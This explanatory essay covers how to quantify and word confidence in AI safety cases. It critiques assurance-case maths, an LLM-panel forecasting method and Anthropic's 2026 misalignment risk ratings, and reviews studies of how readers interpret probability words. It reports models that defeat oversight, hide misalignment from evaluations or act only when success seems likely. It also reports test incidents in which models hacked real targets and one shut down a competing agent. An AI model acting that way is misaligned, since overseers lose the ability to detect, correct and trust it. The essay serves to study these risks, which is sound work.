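2. The assessor decides how the supporting claims relate. Here they reach the same conclusion by different routes, so a problem has to escape both methods. If the methods miss problems independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts: 5% of 10% is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.
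3. The assessor multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, which states the conditions that the step depends on. In this case, it states that the two methods are different enough and sufficient together. At 90% confidence in that, the result is about 89.5%.
4. The assessor carries this figure up to the next step and repeats the process until reaching the top-level claim. Accepted residual doubts either count as negligible or get a confidence figure of their own.

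In the third step, adding a second method reduces confidence in the claim from the 95% supported by testing alone to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but it shouldn't reduce confidence. If the methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim assumes that the assessor has no confidence in the main claim if the side-claim is false, which is safe but can be very pessimistic.

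The second step affects the answer most. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All needed, each building on the one before | Multiply 90% by 89% and 95%, the later confidences if the earlier claims hold | 76.1% |
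| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| Separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| All address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent routes to the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

A reader who sees only "99.7%" cannot tell whether it reflects strong evidence or a generous assumption about how the claims relate. The report should state that assumption next to the number.

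Averages need particular care. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average of 90.5% can describe how much of the total concern the case has removed, but it can't be the probability that every hazard is under control, because that probability can't exceed the 80% for the weakest part.

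### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show what depends on what, with a table of probabilities for each statement. It suits cases where one mistake could spoil several pieces of evidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers use the same specification to derive both a program and its test oracle, the means of judging whether a test output is right. A faulty specification can then produce a faulty program and an oracle that passes it.

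A report based on this network would give the probability that the program is correct after each possible test result: 99.5% if it passes and 59% if it fails. It could also give the chance that an incorrect program passes, which is 33% but falls to 13% if the engineers first check that the specification is testable. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the inputs, and they value the network mainly for such comparisons. Their inputs imply that the program had a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing, so an author who reports only the 99.5% makes the tests look more informative than they were.

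Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. It gives each claim two numbers. Belief is the support for the claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the support against it. If the evidence for and against C4 amounts to 50% support, 10% against and 40% uncommitted, the report would print a belief of 50% and a plausibility of 90%. The wide gap shows that the engineers know little, which a single figure of 70% would hide. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the theory may help in judging evidence, but they advise against using it to combine claims, partly because researchers have proposed many combination rules.

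### The NASA counterexamples

A systematic method for calculating confidence can still give bad answers. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the methods came with a worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs. For nine of the twelve methods, they found inputs that produced implausible results.

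Several methods let good evidence on one point hide missing evidence on another. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Ayoub and colleagues to a system with 21 hazards, most of them backed by a mathematical proof. They supposed that someone had entered the premises of one proof incorrectly, making the proof worthless. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still rated it acceptable.

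Scores could also depend on how the author divided up the hazards. Yamamoto's method, which rates claims from −2 to 2, gave a system with one poorly handled hazard among ten a score of 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". When Graydon and Holloway described the nine other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 1.25. They report a much larger drop for Ayoub's method, from 0.765 to 0.079, but the 0.079 seems to be a slip. It matches the sum of three scores divided by 21, and dividing by three gives about 0.56. The corrected score still changes with the grouping of hazards, but the method no longer switches from accepting the argument to rejecting it.

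A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues was insensitive to whether the list of hazards was complete, which should have been decisive. Reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the resulting confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method, by Nair and colleagues, required assessors to say whether there was information on the competence of the staff who compiled the hazard log. An assessor could truthfully answer yes when the information showed that the staff were incompetent, and the result would then be very high confidence in their work.

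Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because reviewers check the logic first. If a proof were worthless or the hazard list incomplete, the reviewers would judge the argument unsound and not calculate a number. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by confidence that the list is complete, so 0.1% confidence in its completeness would bring the result below 0.1%. This is a good answer to Zhao's network. It deals less completely with hidden weaknesses, since the two concede that their formulas are also fairly insensitive to one weak claim among many. The method relies on a reviewer to notice the weak claim and stop the process, so a reader needs to know how strict the review was.

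Avoiding known counterexamples does not show that a method works. Graydon and Holloway say its inventors must show that it does. They suggest it would help to show that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, that different acceptable arguments for the same system score about the same, and that, over many systems, higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. They found only two attempts at empirical testing, an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither shows that the numbers are fit for deciding whether to release a system. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report consists of derivations and worked examples, so it does not supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway ask for.

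Until such evidence exists, Graydon and Holloway fear that numbers will look more trustworthy than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger and give the example of the Challenger space shuttle. Its engineers were seriously worried about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

### Numbers for an AI cyber case

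Every method above needs someone to supply the first probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and five co-authors tried to find them for a frontier AI system. They expanded part of the cyber template that Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticised, and used the older sum and product rules.

They borrowed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Lacking human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed steady. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus,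 the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

Barrett's team then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the template were to be sustained. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%, including 73% for the worry that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation and 67% for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was put at 19%. When the team repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

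The team treats this narrow spread as a sign of consistency, and it does show that another researcher could repeat the procedure and get similar numbers. But 50 instances of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors, whatever roles they play. Graydon and Holloway had already observed that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. The model gave seven very different doubts nearly the same probability, which could mean that it was giving a general impression of "fairly likely". The Metaculus test does not settle this, because questions with known answers differ from questions about whether a safety argument has a flaw.

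Barrett's team also worked through the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, then update the safety case within five days, then shut the system down within one more day. Using invented but moderate confidences for the elements of this claim, the team calculated an overall confidence of 17% with the product rule and zero with the sum rule. To reach 95%, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the claim's seven elements, and a full safety case has many more elements.

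Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this example and concluded that multiplying the confidences is correct, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps worked. This is because the three steps happen in sequence and all of them have to succeed. Their newer method therefore doesn't produce a higher number. A plan with three uncertain steps in a row is fragile, and the developer would have to improve the plan.

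The team had other reasons for finding such numbers hard to justify. There is little data for forecasting whether executives would really shut down a profitable system. The three steps may share a budget and staff, in which case they are not independent. Most awkwardly, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks nobody has yet imagined. Assurance 2.0 also leaves users to choose how much confidence is enough, and even 95% could be far too low where the possible harm is catastrophic. Barrett's team agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby that these figures are better for comparing versions of an argument than for stating absolute confidence in one.

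### What estimating can reveal

The main reply to the critics is that estimating confidence exposes weak points in a safety case, even if nobody should trust the final figure. In the seven-day example, Barrett's team calculated how much confidence would rise if the developer refuted each of two defeaters. Refuting the evidence that attacks can go undetected for weeks would raise it from 17% to 25%, while refuting the evidence that staff might ignore the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 20%. In the Bayesian network example, the calculation showed that the test oracle was a weak point, because its correctness was an unsupported assumption in the original argument.

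The same exercise is useful for Model A. Reducing the doubt about C4 from 20% to 5% would raise the minimum confidence in C1 from 64% to 79%, while removing all doubt about C2 would raise it only to 69%. The developer should therefore work on D3 before writing more test tasks, even if each estimate is off by a few points.

This is a reasonable defence of estimating as a working method, but it gives less support to publishing a headline figure. Nobody in this debate has compared teams that estimate probabilities with teams that only rank their doubts, so the numbers may add little to a careful discussion. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

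### Presenting the number to executives

Barrett's team proposes giving executives a one-page diagram that shows a confidence figure alongside ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. They count thorough review by outsiders with different incentives as part of scientific agreement. In their mock-up for a cyber case, the quantified confidence is low, and they expect this to prompt justified questions from the decision-maker. They also say a short text should define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with thresholds for money or lives lost.

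They would also like to show risk as a curve, so that executives can see how probability is spread over different amounts of harm, but their analysis could not produce one. They recommend stating the chance that harm will happen rather than the chance that it won't, and having someone other than the designers test the diagram on its intended readers. The diagram could come with a signed statement, an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which the evaluator explains why the judgement is sound and what evidence could disprove it.

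For Model A, the developer could add a few sentences to the disclosure of D3. These figures are invented too:

> We are at least 64% confident in C1. D3 accounts for 20 of the 36 points of doubt. If C1 is false, we estimate a 5% chance that someone uses Model A in a seriously damaging attack within twelve months, given our monitoring. The overall chance of such an attack is therefore at most about 2%. These figures are the judgements of four engineers, whose estimates for D3 ranged from 10% to 35%. At 35%, our minimum confidence in C1 falls to 49% and the maximum overall chance of an attack rises to about 2.6%.

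The board can now see that the engineers' disagreement about D3 changes the confidence a lot but the overall risk only slightly. It can also see that the low overall risk depends heavily on the 5%, and therefore on monitoring that the developer has yet to support with evidence. In C1, the developer says that Model A "cannot" give serious help to attackers, which is a strong word for a claim that may be no more than 64% likely to be true. The board could reasonably ask the developer to replace C1 with a weaker claim that the evidence can support.

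## Stating likelihood and confidence in words

A developer that does not trust its own figures can state its conclusion in words. The developer of Model A put the chance of a seriously damaging attack within a year at no more than about 2%, but could have written only that "the risk is low". Anthropic states the main conclusions of its risk reports in similar terms.

A word like "low" is vague unless the reader knows what range of chances it covers, and for what event, period and population. "Harm" could mean one stolen password or a national blackout. A 2% chance each year grows to about 18% over ten years, if the years are independent. A one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per conversation sounds low, but it amounts to about 100 cases over 100 million conversations.

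### Two published scales

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that was badly wrong and used confidence levels without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of September 2001 prompted Congress to require by law in 2004 that evaluators check whether analysts properly express their uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. In 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a version, *Analytic Standards*, that ties seven grades of likelihood to percentages.

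The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. The version below comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| IPCC term | Chance | Directive 203 terms | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
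| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

The same words mean different things on the two scales. An intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". The IPCC's terms also overlap, so an author can correctly call a 5% chance "unlikely", though "very unlikely" would be more precise.

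Neither scale divides low probabilities finely enough for a safety case about catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues set their threshold for unacceptable risk at one in ten million per year. A risk 10,000 times higher would still be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. On the directive's scale, the 2% chance of a seriously damaging attack for Model A counts as "almost no chance", a description few boards would accept.

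Both systems keep likelihood separate from confidence. In the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. The summary expresses confidence only in words, from "very low" to "very high". The panel's previous report had also tied these words to odds, which made confidence look like a second measure of likelihood. The IPCC's *F. Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defines "high confidence" as "About 8 out of 10 chance" of being correct.

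Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. ODNI also wants analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. Model A's developer could meet both sets of rules with a short statement, again with invented details:

> We judge it very unlikely (a chance below 10%) that anyone will use Model A in an attack costing more than $1 billion within twelve months of its public release. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on four engineers' estimates and on account monitoring that we have not tested. We will revise it if an account shows the model completing a step it failed in our tests.

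### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates several catastrophic risks in words. Its most formal argument concerns "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will, on its own initiative, use that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. Its rating for this risk covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, Model 2, as of 15 July.

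Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains the model on. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that tests should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

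The ratings are much less exact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz sees no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and none of the definitions he goes through ties a word to a number. He calls the resulting conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic also uses "somewhat unlikely" twice in its central argument, but the phrase doesn't appear on either published scale.

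In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic partly defined its likelihood terms through examples. It would consider a serious impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. This is less exact than a percentage, but readers can check it against practice. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that humans no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, so the example no longer fits well with how the company works.

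The argument about misalignment has eight main claims:

| | Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities (they can deliberately defeat oversight) | Unlikely |
| Claim 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Claim 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| Claim 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
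| Claim 5 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Claim 6 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Claim 7 | The list of eight ways to cause a catastrophe | Sufficient |
| Claim 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Anthropic combines these by treating risk as expected harm. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. It then adds up the results. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

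Likelihoods stated in words are hard to multiply, as Claims 3 and 6 show. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 10% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards work. If a pervasively misaligned model always causes a catastrophe unless safeguards stop it, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% × 40%, or 4%. The same words could mean 1% and 90%, which would make the chance 0.1%. Mowshowitz also objects that the two factors are linked. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, oversight has already failed, so the same oversight is unlikely to prevent the harm.

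### From "unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Claim 3 has four supporting claims, each based on different evidence. Claim 3.1 is that misalignment of this kind is "unlikely" because Anthropic had not found it in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. Claim 3.2 is that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. Claim 3.3 is that it is "somewhat unlikely" given how Anthropic trained the two new models. Claim 3.4 is that it is "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the models' behaviour.

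None of the four goes as far as "very unlikely", but moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, depending on how independent they are. For example, several unreliable witnesses can be convincing if they agree and have never met.

Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Suppose also that an assessor would put the chance of misalignment at 50% before seeing the evidence, and that a well-behaved model always produces reassuring evidence. Then calling misalignment "unlikely" implies that a misaligned model would produce the same evidence 25% of the time, because a 20% chance is odds of one to four. Calling it "somewhat unlikely" implies about 54%.

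If the four lines of evidence are independent, the chance that a misaligned model would look reassuring on all of them is 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25, or about 1.8%. The chance that the models are misaligned, given all the evidence, is then also about 1.8%, well within the IPCC's "very unlikely". At the other extreme, any misaligned model that passes the strictest check might pass the rest too. The other three lines of evidence would then add nothing, and the chance of misalignment would stay at 20%.

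Independence here means that, among misaligned models, passing one check does not make passing the next more likely. The checks would not be independent if some misaligned models were good at hiding. Claim 3.1 assumes that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in earlier models, and Claim 3.4 assumes that its assessment would reveal misalignment in the new ones. Both assumptions depend on Claim 1. If 10% of misaligned models could hide well enough to pass all four checks, the combined chance would rise from 1.8% to about 10%. If 20% could, which is one reading of "unlikely" in Claim 1, the chance would be about 18%.

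Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Redwood Research made a related criticism of Anthropic's April report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, saying that alignment and alignment assessments may be "less independent than one might hope". If training had produced a misaligned model, that would be a reason to expect the assessment to work less well. Mowshowitz similarly expects evaluation awareness to undermine the tests far more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

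The 50% starting point matters too. If Anthropic's staff had started at 20%, evidence that moved them to 35% would be a reason for more concern, and Claims 3.2 and 3.3 would weaken the case. Anthropic writes that its experience "suggests" a given rating, which could describe what one line of evidence shows by itself or what the staff believe after considering everything. The step to "very unlikely" may well be right, but readers can't check it without rough numbers and an account of how the evidence overlaps.

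### The change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings began with a practice exercise in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would do much to bring about a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and the situation in summer 2025, and rated the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". They were also "moderately confident" that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

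This wording is better than a bare "low" because "not fully negligible" discourages readers from rounding the risk down to zero, and the separate statement of confidence shows how sure the team was about two of its main reasons. But the conclusion has no numerical scale and no date by which the later catastrophe would have to happen. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relays Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk", but "significant" is also undefined. Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because they were describing the level of risk they saw, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. Undefined words are easier to defend for that purpose than for approving a release.

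Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk "very low". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept that rating for Mythos Preview but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. The rating rose to "low" in August.

Anthropic gave a specific and a general reason for choosing "low" rather than "very low". The specific reason was a series of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's models had hacked three real targets during tests that unintentionally gave them internet access. Mowshowitz points out that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. AISI had also reported on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published. The general reason was increased uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that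 its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution.

News outlets disagreed about what had changed. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, attributed the new rating to uncertainty rather than new evidence. The Japanese technology site ITmedia attributed it to behaviour in tests, including a case in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. Each reading has some basis, because the incidents were both new evidence about the models and a reason to trust Anthropic's monitoring less.

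Lower confidence can legitimately raise a risk rating, because Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, which goes up when Anthropic gives more weight to the possibility that its argument is wrong. But Anthropic became less confident in two assessments and changed only one rating. It left the risk from AI that automates AI research at "low", while writing that it was "less confident in this assessment" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes this rating as the same word with "noticeably less conviction". The increase in risk may have been too small to leave the "low" band, but readers can't check that without knowing where the band ends.

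Anthropic explained its change to the rating for chemical and biological weapons more clearly. It discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months, and revised part of its February assessment from "very low" to "low". A reader can tell that the earlier rating was mistaken and why. For misalignment, a sentence such as "our central estimate is the same as in February, but we now think it more likely that our monitoring would miss a problem" would have made the change equally clear, if that is what Anthropic meant.

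Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic could still rate the overall risk "very low". Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The two ratings are consistent if the overall rating excludes engineered misalignment, but then it covers less than a reader might assume. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium".

### The limitations section

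Shortly before its overall assessment, Anthropic lists four ways in which it could be wrong about misalignment:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

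Each of these affects a specific part of the argument. The first would overturn Claim 1 and much that depends on it. Sudden changes with scale would weaken Claim 3.1, which relies on experience with less capable models. Evaluation awareness could undermine Claim 3.4, and hidden context-dependent misalignment Claim 4.

Strong covert capabilities, evaluation awareness and hard-to-find misalignment would all make a dangerous model look safe, and a model with one of them may well have the others. A reader who treats them as separate small doubts will underestimate the chance that several claims fail together. Mowshowitz adds that a capable model might avoid a harmful action until it expects to succeed, in which case years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

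For a board to act on this list, Anthropic would need to say how likely each possibility is and what the rating would become if it were true. "Low, but high if the models have strong covert capabilities" means something different from "low in any of these cases". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions.

### Words or numbers

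A major reason to use words is that the available numbers are weak. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Graydon and Holloway's worry that confidence figures look more trustworthy than they are applies to risk figures too. Words also suit authors who disagree with one another, because a single percentage would hide the disagreement. On the consequences of automating AI research, for example, Anthropic says that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" and calls very large impacts "at least plausible".

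Some intelligence professionals find even defined words too rigid. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the directive's seven-point scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. The objection is reasonable if the decision would be the same at 60% and 90%, but less so for catastrophes, where chances of one in 100 and one in 100,000 might both be described as "low" yet require very different precautions.

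Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, took the opposite view in *Words of Estimative Probability*. He thought analysts had a duty to decide how likely an event was and then find language that conveyed "our exact judgment". Undefined words let an author skip the first step. They also make it hard to tell whether people disagree. Mowshowitz prefers "medium" to Anthropic's "low", while METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess. They might all have the same probability in mind, or their estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. An undefined rating is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, so its authors can't build a record of how good their judgement is.

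The worry about false precision applies more to single figures than to ranges. A developer could define "very low" as a chance below one in 100,000 per year, "low" as one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and "medium" as one in 1,000 to one in 20. These bands are wide enough for people who distrust precise figures, and they divide a range of probabilities that the published scales leave undivided. If the staff could not agree on a band, the developer could report that some chose "low" and others "medium", and give each group's reasons.

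## How readers interpret probability words, numbers and confidence ratings

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board that had worked on the estimate, and the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

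The board's disagreement worried Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Its members had approved a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant, and he wondered how many of their 28 earlier estimates had the same problem. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other such expressions. A safety team could likewise sign off on "low risk" without noticing that its members interpret it differently.

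### Climate reports

The IPCC's scale ties each term to a range of probabilities to prevent such misunderstandings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret the terms as the scale defines them. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

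One group saw only the sentences. A second group could open the IPCC's scale by clicking a button. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

"Very unlikely" officially means a chance below 10%, but volunteers who saw no numbers in the text gave a median estimate of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17% when the text gave a range beside the words. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although it officially means more than 90%. Across all the terms, 53% of best estimates were outside the official range when the text had no numbers and 41% when it did. Giving readers access to the scale without putting numbers in the text helped only slightly.

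The wording of some sentences may have added to the confusion. To get enough low-probability terms, Budescu and his co-authors rewrote four of the panel's sentences, producing double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who missed the second negative would have given a high number. But Budescu and his co-authors found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the wording probably explains little of the result.

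*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a far larger study that Budescu's team published in 2014, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Among readers who had access to the IPCC's scale, about 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" were below 10%, as the scale defines it. This rose to about 32% among readers who saw the range beside each term, so about two thirds of estimates were still outside the official range even when the text stated it. The ranges did make readers' interpretations more similar across languages.

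### Intelligence reports

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale from Directive 203, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some participants saw only the words, some could click to open the scale, some could hover over a term to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets after the term.

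Wintle and her co-authors compared the range each participant gave with the official range. They divided the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered, so identical ranges score 100%. The average score was 32% for words alone, 39% with the clickable scale, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets. Only 47% of the participants who could click to see the scale did so, and they opened it for an average of two statements out of eight.

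In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected that this measure penalises readers for being precise. The official range for "likely" is 55–80%. A reader who answers 60–75% has understood the term correctly, but scores only 60% because the answer covers 15 of the range's 25 percentage points. They reanalysed the data by measuring how much of each reader's range fell inside the official one. The average rose to 51% for words alone and 82% with brackets, while the clickable scale and the hovering text each scored about 60%. Brackets were still clearly the best format, but readers understood the words better than the original scores suggested.

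Another measure, the share of best estimates inside the official range, allows a rough comparison with the climate studies. The table includes a 2012 survey by Budescu's team, whose results Wintle and colleagues cite.

| Study | Words only | Scale available separately | Range beside each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's team, 2012 (climate) | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu's team, 2014 (climate) | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
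| Wintle and colleagues (intelligence) | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The intelligence scores are much higher, partly because the two scales differ. The IPCC's ranges overlap, and some have only one stated limit, such as "below 33%". Wintle and her co-authors cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw both limits, as in "0–33%". The intelligence scale may also be closer to ordinary usage, since many people, like intelligence analysts, would call a 15% chance "very unlikely".

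An author who wants readers to use a scale should therefore give both limits of the range wherever a term appears. The developer of Model A wrote "very unlikely (a chance below 10%)", but "very unlikely (0–10%)" would probably be clearer. A table of terms in an appendix probably wouldn't help readers much.

### Changing the scale to suit readers

Authors could also redefine the terms to match how readers already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a scale from the answers of about 340 Americans in the multi-country survey. They set the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the point where readers would switch from one to the other. "Very unlikely" covered 0–15%, while "very likely" began at 65% or 75%, depending on the statistical method.

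They then checked the new scale against the estimates of British and Australian readers. About 26% of these estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, and between 40% and 50% fell within the new ones. Part of the gain comes from wider bands at the ends of the scale. "Very likely" covers 10 percentage points on the IPCC's scale and at least 25 on the new one, so more answers are bound to fall inside it.

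Ho and her colleagues also built a scale of probability words from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. It matched the British analysts' usage better than the official American and British scales did. So professionals, too, use these words differently from how their organisations define them.

With the new scale, readers of a safety case would be more likely to understand "very unlikely" as defined, but the definition would be less precise, covering everything from a 15% chance to one in ten million.

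### Why readers and authors differ

Wintle's team also found that readers interpreted terms at the ends of the scale as closer to 50% than intended, though the effect was weaker than in the climate studies. Careless answers may explain part of it. If the author means 5%, a reader can answer at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so careless answers raise the average. They can't explain all of it, because a few stray answers have little effect on a median, and the median for "very unlikely" in the 2009 study was 33%.

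The effect also varies with the material. In the 2012 climate survey, readers barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely", putting them at 44% and 54% on average. In the intelligence experiment the averages were 29% and 73%, slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. Readers' beliefs may explain some of this difference, since Budescu's team found in later studies that people's views on climate change were related to how they read the terms. Wintle's team found no link between political orientation and best estimates, but did not ask about views on foreign policy. AI risk is also a contested subject, so readers' opinions of AI companies could affect how they read "low".

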